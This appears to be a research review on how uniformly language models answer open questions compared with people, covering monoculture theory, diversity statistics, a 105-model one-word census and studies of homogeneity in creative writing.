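# Low behavioral diversity of language models compared with human populations

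## What behavioral diversity means and how it is measured

Behavioral diversity is how much the members of a population differ in their answers or actions when they all face the same question or situation. In AI research, the population consists of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and the systems companies build on them, such as customer-service agents and tools that sort job applications.

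Behavioral diversity is how much the choices of a group vary when its members face the same decision. It can be compared between a group of people and a group of AI systems. For example, a thousand people choosing a restaurant for a visiting relative will pick places across much of a city. If a thousand AI assistants all recommend the same restaurant, each recommendation may be sensible, but the restaurant won't be able to serve everyone. Whether AI systems cluster like this, and how much more than people do, has to be measured, and the answer depends on the kind of question, the models and, to an uncomfortable degree, the statistic a researcher chooses.

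### The idea of algorithmic monoculture

The worry predates chatbots. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and later work starts from that definition. The word comes from farming, where one pathogen can wipe out a region that grows a single crop, and computer-security researchers had long used the same analogy. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary times as well as in the rare shocks that the analogy suggests.

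In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor, the firm that hires second gets the vendor's second choice. If that firm had ranked the candidates independently, it would sometimes have disagreed with the vendor about who was best and hired its own first choice, who is on average better than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions on the ranking errors, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does. When both firms adopt it, however, their hires are worse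 in total than if both had used their own evaluators.

The original definition does not quite cover two models from rival companies, because they are not the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended it to systems built in similar ways, and proposed that systems with common components, such as training data, tend to fail the same individuals. Their tests supported this for common training data. The results were mixed for systems adapted from one large general-purpose model, and depended on the method of adaptation.

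In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a single hiring algorithm leaves as many people jobless as a variety of algorithms would. They take more seriously the objection that a varied set of algorithms pools more information. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper, so this is a partial retreat from its position. The argument about jobs is less reassuring when the harm comes from crowding itself, as in the restaurant example.

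### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same model can answer the same question differently.

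A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 78, 20 and 2%; at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Researchers cannot fully rely on this setting when they query commercial models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested a temperature of 1 from 105 models but noted that providers do not honour such requests uniformly. Parikh therefore reported how much each model varied across its own eight answers as a rough indication of the randomness actually in use.

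The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. At this stage the model can continue text in many voices, because many people wrote the text it was trained on. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it to produce replies that people, or another model used in their place, rate more highly (preference training), or to take actions that score well on a task (reinforcement learning). Either stage could make models more alike, because different companies pretrain on overlapping text and may also post-train toward similar ideas of a good reply.

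Within-model variation is the spread of one model's answers when it gets the same question many times. It comes from sampling and shrinks to almost nothing at a temperature of zero. Between-model variation is the difference between the answers of different models to the same question. In real use, answers also vary because a thousand systems that run on one model have different instructions and customers, and so receive different inputs. Most experiments hold the input fixed. This keeps differences in input from affecting the measurement, but it may overstate how alike the same models would be with thousands of different users.

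### Shared errors and shared decisions

Agreement among models is often desirable, depending on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so it is fine for all models to give it. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, so a population of models that always names the same one is oddly narrow. The paper sorts tasks into eight such categories, from questions with a single verifiable answer to requests for advice. One category is random generation, such as rolling an imaginary die, where no single roll is a mistake but a thousand rolls that all come up four are clearly wrong as a set.

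This report distinguishes shared factual errors from shared decisions. In a shared factual error, a question has a right answer and all the models get it wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one leaderboard that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. In a shared decision, several answers are acceptable and all the models pick the same one.

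A developer can find a shared error with an answer key and remove it by making the model accurate on that question. But models can be perfectly accurate and still share a decision. Testing one reply from one model can't reveal this, because that reply is fine on its own. It can only be detected by comparing replies across a population.

Many real choices have a correct answer only in part. Some job applicants are plainly unsuitable, but beyond that, Bommasani and colleagues observe that people dispute what merit consists of. In such cases, an analyst can remove the part of the agreement that the correct response explains and study the rest, which is called the residual correlation.

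### Measures of spread

Suppose people and models answer a question with five acceptable options. Among people, 30% choose option 1, 25% option 2, 20% option 3, 15% option 4 and 10% option 5. Among models, 85% choose option 1, 10% option 2 and 5% option 3. The usual measures have the following values, where pᵢ is the share of a population that chooses option i and the variance treats the options as points on a scale from 1 to 5.

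| Measure | Formula | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the modal (most common) answer | largest pᵢ | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Agreement rate | A = Σ pᵢ² | 0.225 | 0.735 |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.54 | 0.52 |
| Effective number of answers | exp(H) | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Variance on the 1–5 scale | average squared distance from the mean | 1.75 | 0.26 |

**The agreement rate** is the probability that two independently drawn respondents give the same answer. If pᵢ is the share of respondents who choose option i, the chance that both choose it is pᵢ², and the agreement rate is the sum of these squares over all options. For the models, whose answers split 85%, 10% and 5%, the rate is 0.7225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.735. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure in an experiment with people and language models. Economists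 had earlier called it the coordination index. One minus the agreement rate is the Gini–Simpson index, which biologists use to measure biodiversity as the chance that two random draws belong to different types.

Real samples need a small correction so that nobody counts as agreeing with themselves. If m out of N respondents gave an answer, that answer contributes (m/N) × ((m−1)/(N−1)) to the agreement rate. Without the correction, ten people with ten different answers would appear to agree 10% of the time.

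The agreement rate depends mostly on the common answers, so changes among the rare ones barely affect it. It also does not depend on which option is the most popular. If 85% of the models chose option 5, which only one person in ten chooses, their agreement rate would still be 0.735. Measuring that difference from people requires the agreement between the two populations, Σ pᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the share in the other population. In the original example, a random person and a random model agree 29% of the time. If the models' 85, 10 and 5% were instead on options 5, 4 and 3, they would agree 11% of the time. Low diversity and unlikeness to people are separate findings, and a study can report one without the other.

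**Shannon entropy** measures how uncertain an observer would be about the next answer. It is zero when everybody gives the same answer and reaches ln n when n answers are equally common. Since few readers have a feeling for an entropy of 1.54, researchers often convert it into the effective number of answers, the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. The people in the example spread almost as widely as if they chose evenly among all five options. The models behave as though there were fewer than two. (Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and give entropy in bits; the effective number is then 2 to the power H, and comes out the same.)

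Very different distributions of answers can have the same effective number. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that an effective number near two can mean two answers of similar popularity, or one dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones. For example, the effective number is 2.0 both for a population that splits 50/50 and for one in which 85% give one answer and six other answers get 2.5% each. Two people chosen at random would agree 50% of the time in the first population and 73% of the time in the second, a difference that matters when the concern is many systems acting the same way at once. To distinguish such cases, Schaeffer and colleagues report the share of the top answer alongside the effective number. Entropy also tends to come out too low in small samples, because rare answers are missed.

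Measuring agreement or entropy requires first deciding which answers count as the same, such as whether "crimson" is a different answer from "red". A coarser grouping makes any population look more uniform. The choice of unit can even reverse a result. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human news text had a higher entropy of grammatical constructions (3.34) than text from any of the models (3.22 to 3.28). But when it compared lexical types, which are classes of words in the same formal grammar, all but one of the models were more diverse than the human writers.

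**The variance ratio** suits numerical answers, such as a rating or a sum of money to give away. It is the variance of the models' answers divided by the variance of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio of 0 means that the models all gave the same number. In the example, it is 0.26/1.75, or about 0.15. Unlike entropy, this measure takes into account that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. But it cannot distinguish variety from polarization. If half the models answer 1 and half answer 5, their variance is 4 and the ratio is 2.3, which suggests more diversity than among people even though the models give only two different answers. The ratio also doesn't reflect how far the models' average is from the human average.

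Researchers usually use **cosine similarity** to compare free-text replies, since two replies almost never match word for word. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the reply's content. The similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers average this similarity over many pairs of replies.

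Embedding vectors reflect wordiness and formatting as well as ideas. In Parikh's pilot work, an embedding measure ranked ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in the content of its answers, but the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When asked for one word, the model was in the more conformist half of the models. Jain and colleagues compared several measures with human judgment by asking annotators whether the replies in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the annotators' majority verdict, compared with about 0.65 for a simple measure of word overlap. For questions with a single right answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43, presumably because two correct replies can differ a good deal in wording while a user would call them the same.

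Language models given a definition of what should count as different for each kind of task did better, with correlations of 0.9 or more. This is encouraging, but the test was small (fifteen pairs per category, all written by GPT-4o). Schaeffer and colleagues object on principle to using models to judge how alike models are, because such judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. Questions with one-word answers avoid most of this difficulty, but they cover only behaviour that fits into one word.

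All these measures compare outputs. Tieman (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argues that similarity of meaning does not reveal differences in the processes that generated the text, and proposes inferring those differences from how well a program can compress two models' outputs together. Across 38 models, this measure helped predict which pairs fail together on benchmark tests, beyond what similarity of meaning and capability already predicted. The result is a correlation and concerns only errors, but it is a reason for caution about relying on a single similarity score, since two pairs of models with equally similar outputs in meaning may differ in how often they fail together.

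### How pooled figures mislead

Many studies pool the answers of all their models and report a single number. Consider two trios of models answering a question with options A, B and C. In the fixed trio, one model always answers A, another always B, and the third always C. In the mixed trio, every model spreads its answers evenly over the three options. Both trios produce the same pooled distribution, with one third of the answers on each option, so they have the same agreement rate of 0.33 and the same effective number of 3.

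Now compare copies of one model. Two copies from the fixed trio agree every time. Two copies from the mixed trio agree a third of the time. Between different models the order reverses, with no agreement at all in the fixed trio and one third in the mixed trio. When k models contribute equally to the pool, the three quantities obey

pooled agreement = (1/k) × self-agreement + (1 − 1/k) × between-model agreement.

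This is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓ for the fixed trio and ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅓ = ⅓ for the mixed trio.

Giving every model equal weight in a pooled sample hides the effect of market share. Suppose that of a thousand deployed systems, 600 run on one model, 300 on another and 100 on a third. If each model always takes one action, different from the other two models' actions, then 600 systems do the same thing at the same moment, and two random systems agree 46% of the time. If one supplier wins the whole market, they always agree. If each system instead chooses independently among the same three actions with equal probability, the agreement rate is one third whatever the market shares. An equally weighted pool therefore measures the variety of models on offer, which may have little to do with the variety of systems in use.

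Schaeffer and colleagues borrow three measures from ecology: diversity within plots (alpha), diversity between plots (beta) and total diversity (gamma). For language models, each model is a plot. Ecologists report all three because total diversity doesn't show how species are distributed. Two forests can have the same fifty species in the same numbers, even if every plot in one forest contains all fifty and each plot in the other contains a single species that changes from plot to plot.

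Ballestero and colleagues measured variation within models separately from similarity between models. They asked sixteen models twelve open questions, such as a request to name a city, fifty times each, with no reward for matching or differing. Two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, two different models 37%, and two people 14%. Using different models instead of copies therefore removed a little under half of the excess agreement over the human rate. Low variation within each model and similarity between models both contributed to that excess, and neither model figure could have been calculated from the pooled answers alone.

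### Null comparisons and human baselines

An agreement rate of 0.735 means little without something to compare it with. As Schaeffer and colleagues write, "Homogeneity is a comparative property". One reference point is a null comparison, the similarity expected even if the answers expressed different ideas or the respondents had nothing in common.

For a fixed list of n options, the simplest null is random choice, which gives an agreement rate of 1/n. In the example, that rate is 0.2, and the people's rate of 0.225 is only slightly higher. Where systems make decisions about individuals, Bommasani and colleagues use independence as the null. They divide the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated, which is the product of the systems' failure rates. If two systems each reject 20% of applicants, both would reject 4% of applicants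 by chance. If both actually reject 12%, the ratio is 3. The division is needed because systems with high failure rates fail many of the same people even when their failures are unrelated.

Two free-text replies to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, all of which raise their cosine similarity even when the replies express different ideas. A fair baseline for free text is therefore the similarity between replies to the same prompt that express different ideas. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported similarity between models remains after comparison with this baseline.

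Comparison with even a good null can show only that models' answers are more alike than chance would make them, and people's answers are too. A person asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" will probably say "bee", so agreement between two models on "bee" is not evidence of anything specific to models. The most important comparison is with a human baseline, meaning answers collected from people under matching conditions.

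Comparing people with models requires the same wording, the same permitted form of answer, and the same procedure for merging spellings and synonyms. Sample size also matters for any count of distinct answers, because more respondents produce more of them, so Ballestero and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 people to compare with 50 answers from each model. Their 301 participants all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. A worldwide sample would quite possibly have given more varied answers, in which case the measured gap between people and models is an underestimate. Incentives also differed slightly, since the people could earn a bonus and the models received only instructions.

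It is also unclear whether one model should be compared with one person or with many. Fifty answers from one model resemble those of one person who answers fifty times and forgets each time, but researchers compare them with answers from fifty different people. This seems right here, because a single deployed model may replace many human decision-makers. The result therefore describes a change in the population of decisions, and cannot establish that a model is more repetitive than an individual person would be.

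A newer difficulty is that human participants may use chatbots to write their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of crowdsourced human replies to three prompts, but suspected that a language model had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline. Ballestero and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, hid instructions in the page to catch automated replies, and recorded when participants switched browser tabs. Researchers can instead reuse answers that psychologists have already gathered. Parikh does this with norms that record what people name when given a category. This avoids having to monitor participants, but the researcher can't control how the question was asked.

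## One-word answers to questions with many valid answers

Asking for a single word avoids most of the problems of comparing free text, because two words either match or they don't. For the one-word census, Parikh put 96 prompts to 105 models between July and early October 2026. The models came from more than twenty developers and were released over five years. Ninety-five of the prompts name a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and the other is "Pick a word." Nearly every model answered every prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no other instructions, which produced 78,348 usable answers. A script reduces each reply to its last word, merges plurals and spelling variants, and counts two answers as the same only if they then match exactly.

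The one-word limit could push models toward the obvious answer, so Parikh also ran the prompts without it and took the first answer in each reply. "Oak" accounted for 94% of tree answers with the limit and 95% without it. Names of people were an exception. When asked for a painter, models most often named Picasso with the limit (59%) and Vincent van Gogh without it.

### The surprisal score

Parikh scores each model by how improbable its answers are, given the answers of all the other models. The calculation leaves out the model's own answers, so a model can't make an odd answer look common by repeating it. The surprisal of an answer, in bits, is

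s = −log₂[(c + 1) / (N + V)]

where c is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers from other models, and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal.

"Pick a word", for example, drew 816 usable answers and 122 distinct words. Suppose one model's eight answers were "serendipity" six times, "lantern" once, and one word that no other model produced. Removing them leaves N = 808, so the denominator is 808 + 122 = 930.

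| Answer | Times in the whole pool | Times from other models (c) | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| serendipity | 372 | 366 | −log₂(367/930) = 1.34 bits |
| lantern | 24 | 23 | −log₂(24/930) = 5.28 bits |
| the unique word | 1 | 0 | −log₂(1/930) = 9.86 bits |

The model's average on this prompt is (6 × 1.34 + 5.28 + 9.86)/8 = 2.90 bits. A model that answered "serendipity" all eight times would score 1.35. The headline score is this average over all of a model's answers to all the prompts. Each extra bit means the model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

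In this example, the one unique word contributes more than 40% of the model's score. Surprisal is therefore very sensitive to rare answers, which hardly affect the agreement rate. Surprisal is useful for identifying unusual models, but the share of the top answer better indicates how many systems would make the same choice.

### How concentrated the answers are

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80% of the models' answers. "Oak" accounts for 95% of the tree answers, "hammer" for 95% of the tools and "rose" for 92% of the flowers. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, compared with 5% for "apple". The top answer has a 58% share in the median category. Answers vary much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the top answer, "honesty", has a 23% share.

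People would probably cluster in some of those 28 categories too. "Sahara" makes up 99% of the deserts and "Everest" 96% of the mountains, but this is little evidence of a pattern specific to models. The clustering on "serendipity" is stronger evidence, since nothing in the prompt points to that word.

The 87 models from the major US, Chinese and enterprise developers are at least as concentrated as the whole panel, so small or unusual models don't explain the concentration. The top answer has an average share of 64% among these 87 models, compared with 56% among the other 18, most of which are small open models or models tuned to adopt a persona. Its share exceeds 80% in 31 categories for the first group and 15 for the second. The share for "serendipity" is 49% in the first group and 28% in the second. The two groups have the same top answer in 82 of the 96 categories, so the smaller models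 mostly add rare answers.

Word frequency alone does not explain why models favour the same answers. Parikh listed every answer that any model gave in each category and calculated what would happen if models drew from that list in proportion to how often each word appears in English text. The models' actual favourite in each category would receive 12% of answers on average, but it received 63%. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet it received 4 of 828 vegetable answers while "carrot" received 92% of them. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

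Word frequency is somewhat related to which answers appear. Within a category, the rank correlation between a word's frequency and how often it is given as an answer averages 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. But word frequency doesn't explain which answer is most common or how far it leads the others.

The training text may still play a role that a count of every occurrence can't detect. Writers may usually choose "oak" when they need an example of a tree, even if other tree names are more common overall. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) found that people tend to name more typical members of a category earlier and more often. Models may have learned the same preference for typical examples and then exaggerated it, though the census can't confirm this.

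Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. Among condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% are "mustard". "Tesla" makes up 95% of the inventor answers other than "Edison", and "mango" makes up 77% of the fruit answers other than "apple". Asking for something unusual increases variety only a little. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain prompt, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Ruling out the most popular answer might therefore just shift most models to the next most popular one.

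### Comparison with people

Parikh's human baseline is a set of US category norms that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published in 2004, which covers 20 of the census categories. The participants were undergraduates who typed as many examples as they could, and Parikh took the first one each person gave.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| **All answers pooled, 20 categories** | | |
| Average share of the top answer | 69% | 36% |
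| Average number of answers with more than a 5% share | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| **One vote per model, 14 categories** | | |
| Average share of the top answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers are more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a tree, 31% of the students named "oak" first, compared with 95% of model answers. Models also rarely give some answers that are popular with people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it was the answer in only 3 of 828 model responses.

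Pooling eight answers from every model mixes variation within models with variation between them, whereas each student gave only one answer. Parikh therefore also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. This makes the models look somewhat more uniform than they would if each gave one random answer, because it discards their random variation, while a student's single answer keeps whatever randomness went into it. The pooled figures don't have this bias, and in them the models' top share is still nearly twice the human one.

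The models give 92% of their votes to answers that at least one student gave, but these votes are concentrated on a few of those answers. The models' most common answer matches people's in only 5 of the 14 categories.

Occupations and countries don't fit the general pattern. For occupations there was practically no difference, with "doctor" making up 33% of people's answers and 32% of models' answers. For countries, people's answers were less varied than the models'. Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise gave answers such as Japan, France and Canada. People evidently cluster too when their shared circumstances make one answer obvious. A sample from fifty countries would presumably have given very different answers.

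The age and narrowness of the student sample also matter for other categories. Banks and Connell report that the four dances Americans named most often were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in norms from 1969, but ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in the 2004 set. Answers can also differ by country. In *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026) asked 1,011 Australians aged 18 to 85 to list members of ten categories. The blue tit, the second most frequently named bird in Banks and Connell's British norms, did not appear on the Australian list, but answers for precious stones hardly differed between the two countries.

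Some of the mismatch between the models' most common answers and the students' may therefore be due to when and where the norms were collected. But a broader sample would probably widen the gap in concentration, as it would in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

The difference in procedure is harder to assess, because someone about to list many trees may start with a different one than someone who has to choose a single tree. Wording also has a large effect. "Diamond" makes up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asks for "a precious stone". Parikh therefore repeated six categories in the exact wording of the norms, on the earlier panel of 44 models. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and models the same questions and found a gap in the same direction, which is reassuring. Still, the 20 shared categories tend to have a strong favourite, so the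 gap in the census may be a different size for the other 76 prompts.

### Differences between models

The models vary widely in how conventional their answers are. Scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Phi-4 is an outlier, and the next-highest score is 3.68. Even without Phi-4, the most conventional model's answers are about six times as likely to come from the other models as the least conventional model's answers are. The models that Parikh classes as persona- or community-tuned average 2.50 bits, and small open models average 2.33. The averages for the large US developers (1.54) and the Chinese ones (1.59) are almost identical.

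A high score does not always reflect useful variety. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique among the models, but only 15 of the 22 that Parikh checked by hand fit the category. One that did not fit was "barometer" as a type of weather.

A model can also score high through random variation or through steady but unusual preferences. WizardLM-2, which Parikh places in the persona- and community-tuned group, scores 3.04 bits at the normal temperature setting but only 0.94 at a temperature of zero, where it is the most conventional model in the panel. Its high score therefore depends on random sampling. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. These answers differ from those of most models, so Fable 5 would add variety to a mixed population, but a thousand systems running on it would all name gouda and show almost no variety among themselves.

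Parikh could not separate the two sources of variety this way for every model, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the request for a temperature of zero. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward. Parikh therefore also scored each model's most frequent answer alone, which leaves out most of the random variation. Fable 5 still scored 1.81 bits by this measure, well above the 1.08 bits of the related model Claude Sonnet 5.

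Reasoning before answering apparently leads models toward the common answer, at least on questions where there is nothing to work out. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off.

Models from one developer resemble each other a little more than they resemble the rest. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 that Parikh would expect from the models' general tendency to avoid common answers. Most of the similarity in the census is shared across companies.

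### Trends across releases

Newer models tend to give more conventional answers in four of the six major product lines. Gemini fell from 2.11 bits for version 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, and GPT from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Grok and Qwen also declined. DeepSeek moved up and down, and jumped from 1.61 to 3.23 between two versions that share a pretrained base. That difference must come from later training, which fits Parikh's finding that supervised fine-tuning causes the largest shift toward common answers in open models.

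Claude models' scores followed the general decline, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the panel. They partly recovered in some newer releases, to 1.76 for Fable 5, 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all scored between 1.19 and 1.35.

Across all six product lines, the rank correlation between release order and score is −0.27, a weak decline that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But this comparison mixes models of different sizes, since a developer's early model may be a flagship and its latest a small, fast version. When Parikh compared only models of the same class, the correlation shrank to −0.12, indistinguishable from no trend. Leaving out Claude brings the correlation to −0.40, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data. These results give little basis for predicting whether the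 next generation will be more or less uniform.

An independent analysis would be particularly useful on this point because Claude models helped run the study, build the analysis and edit the text, and were also among its subjects. The basic counts leave little room for bias because they come from exact matching of transcripts that anyone can download, but choices about which models to group or exclude leave more room for it. However, a study biased in Claude's favour would be unlikely to rank a Claude model last for originality.

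### Language, stakes and answer format

All the prompts were in English, so the frequency of "oak" may reflect English-language text as much as the models themselves. The same models might agree on a different tree in Japanese, or not agree at all.

A more basic limit is that no one is worse off if every model says "oak" when asked to name a tree. The models also have no goal to pursue and no information to weigh, so the census is a clean test of whether they share arbitrary preferences, and they plainly do. A system that chooses a supplier or responds to an emergency can use details of its own situation, which could lead separate systems to different choices or give them all good reasons to make the same one. Shared arbitrary preferences would matter most where those details leave several options about equally good.

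Deployed software often asks a model for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, whereas the census asked for one word. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated 31 of the prompts but asked for JSON instead. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the average score fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Asking for XML, another data format, had a similar effect, while asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied.

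Only six of the 44 models, taken individually, showed a statistically detectable change between formats, all toward the common answers. Individual preferences could change completely. For example, Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but did so every time in JSON. Parikh tried only one wording for each format, so the exact figures may not carry over to other requests. But if the direction holds, tests in a chat window overstate how varied the same models' answers are when other software reads them.

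## Open-ended writing and creativity tests

Tests that ask for stories, slogans or lists of ideas are closer to everyday chatbot use than tests that ask for a single word, such as the name of a tree. But their results are easier to dispute, because researchers can compare one-word answers exactly and usually have to compare longer texts with embedding vectors.

### Creativity tests given to people and models

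Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), with a journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, in 2026. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter (Duke University, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*). In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write up to 20 more, each the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

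Wenger and Kenett measured variety in a population by joining each respondent's answers to a prompt into a single text and converting it to an embedding vector. The distance between two respondents is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so identical answers have a distance of 0. For the main comparison, they used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that similarity between models from the same developer could not explain the result.

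| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, so these differences are very large. The very small p-values deserve less weight, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. A different set of seven models might have given noticeably different figures.

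Models wrote longer answers than people on the Alternative Uses Task, and long answers in the same style can look alike even when they propose different uses, so format could have made the models seem more similar. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, which raised the average distance between models from 0.427 to 0.459. When they then kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, with an effect size of 1.1. Format appears to explain part of the gap on this test, but the remaining gap is large by the usual standard for effect sizes. The human answers also varied about as much as those from older studies, which psychologists had run in person before chatbots were common.

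Using models from different companies added almost no variety. Five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441 on an extended set of objects, compared with 0.445 for the models from separate developers. The Llama models differed in size and version, and copies of one model would presumably have been closer. A system prompt with instructions to give bold, original answers and a promise of $200 for the top score raised the distance between models to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. A prompt for bland, unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from any change to the default instructions.

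### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known study of similarity in open-ended writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues started with 37,426 real user queries to GPT-4 and kept the 26,070 that have many reasonable answers, such as requests for a slogan or a short story. They chose 100 of these and gave each one to 25 models, 50 times per model, at a temperature of 1.

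For each model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 replies. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models to the same prompt had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

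Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs from the whole collection of replies had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Compared with that, replies with a similarity of 0.8 look nearly identical. Most of the later dispute is about whether this is the right comparison.

### Which pairs of replies make a fair comparison

For their null comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. This is stricter than using random pairs from the collection, because any two sensible replies to one prompt will be more alike than a random pair such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

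Schaeffer and colleagues used replies from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, and identified different ideas in two ways. First, they clustered the embedding vectors of the replies to each of 50 prompts and kept pairs of replies from different clusters. Because this method defines ideas with the same vectors used to measure similarity, they also had a language model read replies to 15 of the prompts and assign each reply one core idea.

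| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two replies share an idea, since between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas reach it. Same-model pairs still show convergence, exceeding 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs when ideas are identified by clustering, and 3.1 times as often when they are labeled by a language model. These ratios depend considerably on the threshold, falling to 1.3 and 1.5 at 0.7.

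The last row of the table and the remaining two- to threefold effect both describe repetition within a single model. For pairs of different models, Jiang and colleagues reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while the medians for replies that express different ideas are 0.70 and 0.72. As far as an average can be compared with a median, the least similar pairs of models are about as close as replies with different ideas, and only the most similar pairs are clearly closer. The stricter comparison therefore weakens the claim of similarity between different companies' models more than the claim that each model repeats itself.

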